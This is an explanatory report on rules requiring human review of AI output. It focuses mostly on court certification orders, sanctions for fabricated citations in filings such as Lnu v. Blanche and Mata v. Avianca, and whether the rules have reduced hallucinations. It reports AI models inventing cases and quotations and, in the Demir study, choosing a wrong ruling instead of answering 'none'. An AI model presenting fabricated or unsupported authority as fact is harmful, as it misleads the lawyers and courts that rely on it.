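# Rules that require human review of AI output, and whether people follow them

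## What do human-review rules for AI output require, and what counts as following them?

A review rule is an organisation's requirement that a person check the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before anyone uses, files, publishes or sends it. Courts, newsrooms, academic journals, hospitals and companies have adopted such rules since chatbots that write fluent text came into wide use in late 2022. The rules apply to drafted work such as legal briefs, news articles, research papers, clinical notes, business reports and computer code. The rationale is that AI tools make mistakes, which a competent person can catch by checking the output.

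*Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a disciplinary order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, shows how human review can fail. A lawyer named Mike Singh Sethi signed and filed an immigration brief that cited two nonexistent court cases, most likely invented by an AI tool. Sethi had "reviewed" the draft, but no licensed attorney had read the cases it cited. The order raises the questions of what a review rule must require a person to do and how anyone could tell afterwards whether the person did it.

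Sethi's firm had banned generative AI and required its brief writers, law graduates without a licence, to check all their citations. A licensed attorney then reviewed and signed the brief. The false citations were still filed because the reviewing attorneys did not normally check the writers' citations. The government's lawyers did not flag them either when they answered the brief. The Ninth Circuit fined Sethi and William Rounds, the colleague who argued the appeal, and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It attributed the severity of the sanctions to their repeated lack of candour about where the errors came from. The court found that the original breach occurred when the brief was signed and filed, and using AI was not in itself an offence.

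### Five kinds of rule

The strictest rule is a ban on using AI. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that the federal court for the Western District of North Carolina requires lawyers to certify with every brief that AI did not help prepare it. A ban makes review unnecessary only if people obey it, and when they don't, it may make reviewers less alert. Sethi and Rounds told the court that they had not suspected AI, partly because the firm prohibited it.

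Disclosing that somebody used AI doesn't show whether anyone checked the result. Canada's Federal Court and the courts of Nova Scotia, Yukon and Manitoba ask lawyers for this disclosure, according to the International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, ordered lawyers to disclose AI use in June 2023 but withdrew the order about a year later as no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, Law360 reported.

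Attestation, which lawyers usually call certification, is a signed or clicked statement that someone did the required check. Two days before Fuentes, Judge Michael Baylson had ordered lawyers who used AI to disclose it and certify the accuracy of every citation to the law or the record. (Both orders appear in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*) The wording of such certificates varies. Among the orders that Yeary (2026) collected, one from a court in Erie County requires a statement that a human being has verified and reviewed the filing, without specifying what to compare it with. Two federal judges in California require a statement that the filer "has reviewed the source material".

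A signature can count as an attestation even without a special certificate. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, points out that under Rule 11, which governs filings in US federal trial courts, a lawyer's signature has long certified that the filing rests on a reasonable inquiry.

Mandatory verification requires the reviewer to check each claim, quotation, citation or instruction in the draft against a source outside the AI system. The Ninth Circuit, for example, told its lawyers to read everything cited in a filing, whether or not AI drafted it. Many rules require verification and attestation in the same sentence, so the two are easy to confuse, but a person can do either without the other.

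The last form of review is approval by a second person, or four-eyes review. Sethi's firm adopted this after the court's inquiry, hiring a licensed attorney to read all its brief writers' work. The firm already had a second reader in Sethi, so how much the new one adds depends on whether they open the cited cases.

### What the reviewer is up against

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce an invented citation as smoothly as a real one. Invented content that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. In a May 2026 decision quoted in Rumberger's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, the Florida Supreme Court described hallucinations as material that "appears plausible but is in fact inaccurate".

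The Ninth Circuit distinguishes two types of error. A fabrication is a case or quotation that does not exist. An inaccuracy cites a real source that does not support what the draft says about it. A search in a legal database quickly reveals a fabricated case, but finding an inaccuracy requires reading the source closely. For that reason, the court thinks inaccuracies may be more dangerous in the long run, and it notes that they remain common in newer models that fabricate less.

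Sethi's request to replace the invented "Eduardo v. Garland" with a real case, *Udo v. Garland*, illustrates the difference. The brief had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can corroborate an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports once, to distinguish an earlier case, and does not support the point. A reviewer who checked only whether the case existed would have passed the corrected citation.

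The other difficulty is that reviewers may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it and using their own judgement. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, draw on earlier experiments to argue that users often accept incorrect AI recommendations, and that adding explanations does not reliably fix this. They use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how far people rely on a system and how far its performance warrants it. People trust a tool more with each use if it is usually right, and serious failures may be too rare to correct that trust. This is a perspective article without new data, so its account of how reliance builds up is a hypothesis. It still suggests why requiring a person to review a draft may achieve less than the rule's writers hoped.

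### Four stages that look like one

Saying that an organisation follows its review rule can mean that the rule exists, that the reviewer attests to having checked the output, that the reviewer performs the check, or that the check finds the error. Any of the first three can be true when the next is false.

The first gap is between having a rule and getting an attestation. Ontario requires lawyers to certify that every authority they cite is authentic. In the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026), a lawyer filed a written argument that lacked the certificate and contained seven false quotations. *Lnu* is an example of the second gap, in which someone signs without having read the cases.

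The third gap is more awkward because it depends on what counts as a check. In a New York shipping case, lead counsel looked up the cited cases in LexisNexis, a legal database, and confirmed that they were real and relevant. According to the lawyers' explanation, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025), nobody compared the quotations with the opinions word for word. This could be called a check that missed the error or a failure to check. Spill's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI Hallucination Errors* reproduces a passage in which a judge in another case took the stricter view of a similar excuse. The lawyer had written of checking "the cases but not the quotes", and the judge answered that nobody has checked a case without verifying that it contains the quotation or supports the proposition.

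It seems clearer to treat a check as applying to a particular claim rather than to a whole document. The New York lawyers, for example, checked that the cases existed and were relevant, but did not check the quotations. *Kapahi* may be similar. The cases were real and their citation numbers were correct, but the quotations were not authentic. Justice Myers suggested, as a hypothesis, that counsel might have confirmed that AI-supplied cases existed without reading them for the quotations. Counsel denied using AI, and the judge made no finding on the point and referred the matter to the Law Society of Ontario. If the hypothesis were right, counsel could arguably have signed Ontario's certificate in good faith, because every authority was authentic.

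### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the stages can differ. Suppose an organisation produces 1,000 AI drafts, and 50 of them (5%) contain a serious error ("bad drafts"). Reviewers attest to having checked 95% of all drafts but check only 60%. When they check a bad draft, they find the error 70% of the time (the detection rate). Suppose also that bad drafts are as common among the drafts they check as among those they skip.

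Reviewers check 30 of the 50 bad drafts and catch 70% of those, or 21. They miss the other 9, and nobody checks the remaining 20, so 29 of the 50 bad drafts get through. The organisation's records show 95% compliance, but at least 350 of its 950 attestations are false.

In general, the number of errors that get through is

drafts × error rate × (1 − share checked × detection rate)

or, here, 1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 29. The attestation rate does not appear in the formula. If the organisation chases up its missing signatures and reaches 100%, the result is still 29, unless the chasing also makes people check. Checking every draft at the same detection rate would cut the figure to 15. Perfect detection on the same 60% of drafts would cut it to 20.

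The figure of 29 depends a good deal on the assumption about which drafts people check. Reviewers who can sense a doubtful draft and focus on it will do better than 29. Those who skip the long drafts with the most citations will probably do worse.

### What the usual measures pick up

Most published figures on human review concern the first two stages, because those leave a paper trail.

| Measure | Stage it captures | What it misses |
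|---|---|---|
| Number of organisations with a policy | A rule exists | Whether anyone signs or checks |
| Certificates filed, boxes ticked, survey answers | The person attests | Whether the statement is true |
| Time on screen | Weak evidence that the person performed a check | Whether the reader opened a source |
| Edit rate | Some of the checking and some of its results | Style changes count as edits; an unchanged draft is ambiguous |
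| Errors found later | Failures at the third or fourth stage | Errors that nobody has noticed; which of the two stages failed |

Surveys belong in the second row, since a respondent who reports checking is making an informal attestation. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cites government research on organisations that have adopted AI. Of these organisations, 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures show what organisations believe, or wish to report, about themselves. Bryan Garner observes in the *ABA Journal* that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers now check their citations.

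Edit rates are hard to interpret, although they look more objective. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that reviewers may approve most outputs unchanged because the model is good or because the review is a formality. In the worked example, the rate changes little with the quality of review. If reviewers alter a draft only when they find a serious error, they approve 97.9% of drafts unchanged, compared with 95% under flawless review and 100% under no review. An organisation that does not know its true error rate cannot tell where in that five-point range it sits.

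Errors found later are at least evidence of real failures, but they give only a minimum number, not a rate. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court cases involving AI hallucinations had passed 1,600 entries when Steptoe described it, but nobody knows how many filings contained an error that no judge or opponent noticed. Estimating a detection rate requires knowing the total number of errors, as when an organisation plants them.

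### Nominal and genuine review

Nominal review is review that an organisation records as done but that could not have changed the result, because nobody compared anything with a source. Kasneci and Kasneci use the related term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. The two ideas overlap but are not identical. For example, the review was nominal even though Sethi had the legal training and the power to stop the brief.

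Part of the trouble is that rules are often vague about what the human is for. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite a count of more than forty US government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions, and complain that regulators tend to add a person without equipping that person to succeed. They distinguish nine roles a human might play, including correcting errors, bearing accountability and being a mere "warm body". These distinctions help explain why a signature on drafted work can seem adequate. The signature in *Lnu* made someone accountable, so the court knew whom to suspend, but it did not correct the errors.

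The ICO has set out what real review needs in more detail than most official bodies have. Its guidance covers automated decision-making (ADM), which means decisions that seriously affect people, such as refusing credit or a job, and are made without "meaningful human involvement". The guidance doesn't cover drafted documents as such, so its criteria apply to them only by analogy. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, says reviewers should have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge the system, a manageable caseload and enough time. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) adds that the person must step in while the outcome can still change and must consider the data and factors behind the decision. The person must do this for every decision, so ad hoc spot-checking is not enough, and the organisation should record how they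 took part.

That second document is a draft. The law firm Edwin Coe, in its briefing *AI and Recruitment*, expected the final version later in 2026, with a statutory code to follow. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, ministers can also decide by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

For a legal brief, the criteria would require a reviewer who can tell whether a case supports the argument, has the authority to hold back the filing, does not report to the person waiting for it, and has time to open the sources. These conditions make a genuine check possible but don't guarantee one. The requirement to take the underlying data into account comes closest to describing the check itself, and it is the one Sethi plainly failed to meet.

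In recruitment, the ICO found the same failure among employers. Most of those in its *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their software only supported human decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose the candidates. In one case study, the manager had been trained to review every score, but read the applications the tool had marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counted those rejections as solely automated, even though a human had clicked the button. An employer like this could honestly tell a survey that it checks its outputs. A reviewer of AI drafts can divide their attention in the same way, opening the sources for a draft that reads badly but not for one that reads well, though either can contain a hallucinated citation.

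## What do courts require of people who file AI-drafted documents?

The best-known failure to check an AI draft happened before any court had a rule about AI. In early 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York injury lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a filing in a passenger's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Schwartz could not practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that LoDuca had read the filing for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases it cited, several of which did not exist.

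Schwartz had come closer to a real check, because he searched for the full text of one decision, "Varghese". He could not find it, but let it go to the court anyway. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to send letters to every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion, as LawSites reported in *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023). He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, but wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem promptly.

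Judge Brantley Starr, in northern Texas, acted before that ruling. On 30 May 2023, three days after the *New York Times* reported the case, he became the first judge to issue a standing order (a general instruction for every case before him) on generative AI. Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown reproduce it in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* Everyone appearing before Starr had to certify either that AI would draft no part of any filing or that a person would check the AI's language "using print reporters or traditional legal databases".

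Those last words refer to a source outside the AI system, so rereading the draft would not satisfy the requirement. Schwartz made this kind of check when he searched for "Varghese" and did not find the case. The weakness of Starr's certificate is that lawyers file it when they first appear in a case, usually before they have written the briefs. They are therefore promising to check the briefs rather than stating that anyone has done so.

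### What a signature already means

LoDuca had a duty to check the cases even without an AI certificate. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to pleadings, motions and other papers in federal civil cases, except for the exchange of evidence before trial, which has a similar rule of its own. By presenting a paper, the signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, it has no improper purpose, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and its denials of fact have a reasonable basis. A court that finds a breach may impose whatever sanction is enough to deter a repetition, and normally holds the signer's firm jointly responsible.

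The rule does not specify how much inquiry is reasonable or mention reading every cited case, so judges have interpreted it. Magistrate Judge Fuentes, in the Illinois order that he later withdrew, presumed that signers had "read and analyzed all cited authorities". Magistrate Judge Jason Robertson (2026), in *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, tells litigants in eastern Oklahoma that a reasonable inquiry "requires human verification of cited authority". Both interpretations seem fair, since a lawyer can hardly know that existing law supports an argument without reading it.

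Rule 11 is weaker as a means of enforcement. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) summarises the doubts of law professor Jessica Gunder, who points to the rule's "safe harbor", which lets a party escape sanctions by withdrawing or correcting a paper after the other side objects. Judges who want to act without a motion from the other side face extra procedural hurdles. Gunder expected courts to punish filers for citing invented cases only when they knew the cases were false or deliberately ignored the obvious.

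According to Rodriguez, many federal judges have sanctioned lawyers for AI hallucinations they did not know about, while others have let such lawyers off. Individual fines have ranged from $250 to $7,500. Rodriguez considers this too inconsistent to deter anyone, and proposes amending Rule 11 to remove the safe harbour for hallucinations and clarify what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves.

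### How the wording differs

The least demanding AI rules require only disclosure. Yeary reports that a local rule in Starr's district, the Northern District of Texas, requires filers to disclose on a brief's first page that they used generative AI, and that the judge may ask which parts the AI wrote. In June 2023, Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade asked filers to name the program they used and identify the passages it had drafted. He also required a certificate about leaks of confidential business information to the program, but it did not cover the filing's accuracy.

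In *Perez v. Evans* (2025), a man representing himself in New York stated seventeen times in one filing that he was using ChatGPT. The filing still contained invented citations and quotations. Judge Vernon Broderick declined to sanction him, partly because he had admitted using ChatGPT, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of court decisions.

Robertson rules out that kind of leniency. He does not require disclosure, and under the heading "No Safe Harbor Through Disclosure" he warns that disclosure will neither excuse an inaccuracy nor reduce the sanction. Broderick's approach rewards candour, which courts badly want once something has gone wrong, but people may start to treat disclosure as a substitute for checking the document.

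Other judges add a certificate of accuracy. In Hawaii, Judge Leslie Kobayashi requires filers to name the tool and certify that they have checked any portion it drafted, "including all citations and legal authority", as quoted in Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. Chief Judge Scott Palk of western Oklahoma uses almost the same words in *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, so some judges in the state's eastern and western federal courts disagree on whether to ask for disclosure at all. A standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia requires filers to certify under penalty of perjury. Under the order, mistake, lack of time and lack of technical expertise will not usually count as good-faith excuses.

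All of these certificates apply only if someone used AI, and the person signing the filing may not know whether anyone did. Castel saw no evidence that LoDuca had asked Schwartz anything about his research, so LoDuca could have left out an AI certificate in good faith. Judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses this by requiring a certificate in every filing in her Colorado cases, whether or not anyone used AI. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the certificate, so Schwartz would have had to sign under this rule.

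Wang's order sets a looser standard for the check. The filer "or another human" must have reviewed AI-drafted language for accuracy, and the citations must refer to real cases. The order does not separately require that those cases support the points they are cited for.

The rules of Judge John Cronan, in Manhattan, come with a form, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Model Certification Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025). Filers check a box to show whether they personally reviewed the filing, and the box for those who did not includes a note that this violates the court's rules. The form also has space for filers to list the steps they took to verify the authorities and factual claims that the AI generated.

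The form's blank lines are probably more useful than its boxes. If a filer writes that they looked up each case on Westlaw and compared the quotations, a judge could test that claim by asking for the search history. A vague answer such as "reviewed carefully" gives the judge a reason to ask more. However, the form does not require an item-by-item record, and a person willing to tick the first box falsely can also invent the steps.

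Magistrate Judge Peter Kang's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Peter H. Kang* (2023) doesn't require a certificate, but it regulates more of the process. Lawyers in his San Francisco cases must label any document that AI helped draft and keep records that identify the AI's passages. They must also be able to show that they complied, for instance by keeping their prompts. The court may sanction lawyers who fail to double-check a citation or fact that AI supplied. The records would be more useful for showing what the AI wrote than what a human checked.

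Kang's order exempts "traditional" research and word-processing tools, such as Lexis, Westlaw and Microsoft Word. That distinction was workable in July 2023, but by May 2026 a court order in Miami listed Lexis and Westlaw's own AI products as generative AI. That same month, Kang cited his AI provisions in refusing to add AI terms to a confidentiality order, according to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026). Lawyers have still filed apparent AI inventions before him. In *Hill v. Workday* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he attributed the problem to "the simple failure to check citations".

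Bans on AI drafting have the same problem with definitions. The certificate in western North Carolina exempts AI built into traditional legal research tools. Yeary notes that the filer also certifies that an attorney or paralegal checked every statement and citation, so the court did not rely on the ban alone. Judge Newman, in southern Ohio, forbids using AI to prepare any filing but allows information from legal and internet search engines and Microsoft's office software. Word now includes Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, so it's unclear whether the ban covers a paragraph that Copilot wrote.

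### Florida replaces the certificates

Florida tried local certificates first. In January 2026, the trial courts of Miami-Dade and Broward counties, the state's two largest circuits, ordered filers to disclose their use of generative AI and certify that they had independently verified its output. According to the texts in Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*, Miami-Dade's certificate covered facts, legal authority and citations, while Broward's also mentioned quotations, paraphrases and legal analysis.

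On 19 May the Miami-Dade and Broward circuits issued matching orders. The Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), which covers Miami-Dade, adopted something close to Broward's longer list. Signers now had to certify that they had "read and verified the accuracy of every citation". The order exempted routine legal research, cite-checking and edits for grammar or clarity.

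Nine days later, the Supreme Court of Florida overrode both orders in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026). It called the circuits' orders reasonable but complained of a "patchwork" of differing obligations. From 15 June, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". This applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves, whether or not they used AI. Local courts may still warn people about AI, but may no longer impose their own disclosure or certification requirements. The court made the change without consulting first and took comments until 11 August. *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (Chase, 2026) had already rescinded another Florida circuit's AI order on 1 June.

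Under the new statewide rule, the signer represents that the citations are right, whereas the Miami-Dade certificate covered what the signer had done. The signer must have read the document, but the rule does not mention reading the cited cases. An older clause, on whether there are good grounds for the filing, applies only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause on citations has no such qualification.

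New York changed its rules at about the same time. Part 161, in the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), has made it state policy since 1 June that courts should neither ban AI drafting nor require people to disclose it. Judges who want a rule may adopt a model one, under which a signature certifies that the signer carefully reviewed the document and that it contains nothing fabricated. Unlike Florida judges, they may still write their own.

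Two hypothetical lawyers show how much a rule's wording matters. One read none of the cited cases, but every citation happens to be correct. The other checked each citation but missed one invented quotation. The answers below are interpretations of the rules' text, and no court has confirmed them.

| Rule | Opened nothing, citations correct | Checked, missed one invented quotation |
|---|---|---|
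| Rule 11 | Arguably a breach | Probably no breach |
| Judge Wang's certificate | Possibly true, if rereading the draft counts as review | Probably true |
| Judge Cronan's form | False, or an admitted breach | True |
| Florida's statewide rule | True | False |
| New York's model rule | False | Half true |

Florida's rule is the easiest to enforce, because a court can establish that a quotation is missing from an opinion without investigating how the lawyer checked it. The rule doesn't penalize lawyers who check carelessly but happen to file accurate documents. In practice, the other rules mostly don't either, since a judge rarely has a reason to ask about the checking until a citation turns out to be wrong.

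### Does a certificate add anything?

Courts can almost certainly require these certificates. In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* (2026), a plaintiff argued that Wang's order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, and intruded on confidential legal preparation. Wang rejected the challenge to her own order in a few sentences, calling the arguments meritless. *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy post on the case, argues that the requirement is constitutional because courts already make lawyers state word counts, confirm that they have served papers on the other side and disclose who funded certain briefs. This seems right, but it shows only that judges may demand a certificate, and most critics doubt that they should.

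Grossman, Grimm and Brown object mainly that individual judges' standing orders on AI are redundant. They find it hard to imagine what one judge's order would add if the threat of Rule 11 sanctions does not deter a lawyer. They also complain that the orders are vague. A lawyer who tidies a brief with Grammarly, or searches a legal database with AI features, may not know whether to disclose it. They worry that lawyers will therefore avoid useful tools, including ones that could make legal help cheaper. They would still accept warnings, disclosure by people without lawyers, and court-wide rules made after public comment.

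The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, asked for comments on a proposed rule. It would have required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted the document or that a human had reviewed the generated text for accuracy and approved it. In one of the responses that Paykin (2026) recounts in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, the lawyer Carolyn Elefant asked whether someone "uses" AI if they consider its suggested wording and reject it, or rewrite it until only a few words are left.

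The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 and reminded lawyers that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise sanctionable offence. Paykin also writes that most federal judges who issued AI orders have since withdrawn or narrowed them or let them lapse, but gives no source for this. Some judges were still adopting rules in late 2025, including Broderick in October and Wang in December.

Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, thinks even the statewide rules are unnecessary, because lawyers who cite cases they have not read are incompetent with or without AI and can already be punished under the existing conduct rules.

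Defenders reply that sanctions come too late. The law professor Raymond Brescia, whose argument Rodriguez also summarises, argues that advance rules complement later punishment. An advance rule gives notice and makes ignorance a poor excuse. Schwartz is the best example in their favour, since he said he had no idea that ChatGPT could invent a case. Despite the publicity since then, a lawyer in Queens told a court in July 2025 that he had not known AI tools "could fabricate cases", according to Ropes & Gray. The judge found that his explanations shifted and penalised him $1,000. He may not have been telling the truth, but a signed certificate would have made ignorance harder to claim.

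Certificates also give courts and opponents some procedural leverage. If a filing lacks one, Wang may strike it without considering its substance or finding a false citation. In the Georgia court, a knowingly false certificate could be perjury as well as a breach of Rule 11. Yeary advises lawyers to read their opponents' certificates closely for signs of where a filing might be weak.

The critics seem to be right that a certificate adds no new duty, because signers already had to check their filings. A certificate can still make a breach easier to prove and harder to excuse. It is more doubtful that it makes signers look up the cases they cite. LoDuca had signed under penalty of perjury without looking up a single citation.

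England's courts have so far sided with critics of compulsory disclosure. Paykin reports that in *Ayinde* and a companion case, both involving fabricated citations, the Divisional Court held that lawyers' existing duties and professional regulators provided enough discipline, and did not require lawyers to disclose AI use.

Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration of AI use but has tried to address the objection about vagueness. Its notice applies when AI creates or generates content, and exempts tools that "merely suggest changes, provide recommendations, or critique content" that a human has already written. Under that test, a lawyer could run a finished brief through Grammarly without declaring it. Yukon's Supreme Court has no such exemption in the text that Grossman, Grimm and Brown quote. The court asks anyone who relies on AI for research or submissions "in any matter and in any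 form" to name the tool and its purpose.

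## Have court rules reduced fabricated citations?

Judges adopted AI orders to keep fabricated citations out of court filings, but there is no good evidence on whether the orders work. In early 2026, almost three years after Judge Starr's first order, courts were still catching more than 400 cases of hallucinated material a quarter. The number appears to have fallen since then, and the researcher who keeps the count mainly credits better AI models.

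Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 because he could find little data on them. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and covers the United States best because its court records are easier to get.

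Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, tracks decisions, so a bad filing enters it only after a judge has written about it. The court must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, except in a few decisions that he includes as a judgement call. The database therefore misses errors that nobody noticed, and probably most of the errors that a lawyer quietly withdrew after the other side complained.

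### The apparent decline in 2026

Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) gave the total as 719 in January 2026. It reached 1,455 by 17 May and 2,334 by 23 November. A running total can only rise, so the quarterly figures show the trend better. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would total about 200.

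Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, 225 more than the January total. A few of the 225 may date from the last weeks of 2025, but many were probably late discoveries. The third quarter would need only 86 more cases to match the first quarter's current figure. Late additions on that scale wouldn't close the gap for the fourth quarter, although its figures are also the least complete.

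Charlotin's explanation, that models and tools have improved, is plausible but hard to confirm. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free version and checked the roughly 8,000 resulting citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not last, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the experiment provides little evidence about the models people were using by mid-2026.

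The errors may also have changed. Robert links to a Law.com report of 16 November whose headline suggests that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit had already written in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. If the errors have changed, the count could fall even though people file as many bad citations as before, because a false account of a real case is harder to spot.

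Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October involved a real authority that did not support the claim. This error is subtler than fabrication and is common, but the count doesn't show that it is replacing fabrication, because many filings contain both. Charlotin's entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones. Showing such a shift would require a quarterly count of matters that involve misrepresentation alone.

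Demir's experiment suggests that recent models still make the subtler error. Six language models read passages from court opinions and chose which legal ruling a cited case stood for. When none of the listed rulings was correct, the models still picked one 38% to 86% of the time, even though they could choose "none of these". Most were inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

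### Why the trend can't test the rules

Even a real decline would not show that court rules caused it, partly because of the delay between filing and decision. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in January 2026 and the court ruled in November. Florida's statewide rule took effect in mid-June, so it can explain little of the third-quarter figure.

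The detection of fabricated citations also changes over time. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a librarian describes an alert on the legal database Westlaw that found decisions by searching for Westlaw's standard warning about hallucinated cases. The alert stopped working when Westlaw reworded the warning. Judges may look harder for fake citations as they hear more about them, or write about them less once such citations seem routine.

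Meanwhile, far more people are using AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but an increase that large is probably real. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. So the rules could have made each AI-drafted filing less likely to contain fabricated citations, even as the total number of filings with them rose.

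Judges' orders on AI may not reach most of the people who file fabricated citations. In April 2026, one tracker listed 1,345 incidents, involving 803 people without lawyers and 509 lawyers, according to an updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Many of the orders apply to everyone, but people without lawyers are less likely to know about them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) adds that people without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. *The New Pro Se* (2026) suggests that AI may lead people to file cases they would not otherwise have filed, which would increase the number of people in court without lawyers.

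The orders cover only part of the court system. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI* reports that about 40 judges outside the bankruptcy courts had issued AI orders, while *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* puts the number of orders at more than 100. If judges with certification rules heard 10% of all cases and the rules halved fabricated citations in those cases, the national total would fall by 5%, slightly less than the drop between the first and second quarters of 2026.

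*Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026) concludes that disclosure requirements "of all kinds are not working" because courts and opposing lawyers have caught more than 1,500 US instances. The article may be right that another certificate adds little to Rule 11, but the count doesn't establish this because it includes instances from courts with no disclosure requirement.

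Comparing courts that have rules with courts that don't can also mislead, because judges often adopt orders after an incident, as Starr did after *Mata*. If the courts with the worst problems act first, their rules will look useless or even harmful. A before-and-after comparison can make rules look more effective than they are, because a judge who issues an order after an unusual run of fake citations would probably see fewer the next year anyway.

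### A comparison that would answer the question

No published study appears to compare courts with and without certification rules, or to count the certificates filed. Federal courts would be a good place to do both, because many assign cases to judges at random. In a district where only some judges require certificates, similar people should appear before both groups of judges.

Researchers could sample briefs from both groups and look up every citation, whether or not anyone had complained about it. They would count how many briefs contained a false citation and how many carried the required certificate, separately for lawyers and people representing themselves. They would also check briefs from before the orders to see whether the two groups started out with similar error rates.

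If 1% of briefs contain an invented case and certificates halve that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software can now do most of the looking up of cited cases, which makes a sample this large more practical.

Florida's short-lived local certificate requirements offer another test. If they helped, false citations should have been rarer in Miami-Dade and Broward than in circuits without them, and the gap should have narrowed after the statewide rule replaced the local ones in June.

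Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts that would require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would give a better count of the errors courts punish, but researchers would still need to know how many filings had no errors.

### Who gets caught

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, examined 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, dated June 2023 to early October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing contained errors known or suspected to have been caused by AI. Lawyers working alone made up half of the 129 firms and government offices involved, and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers another 40%. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of cases and defence lawyers in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, which was ChatGPT in 18 cases and one of Westlaw's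 AI tools in six.

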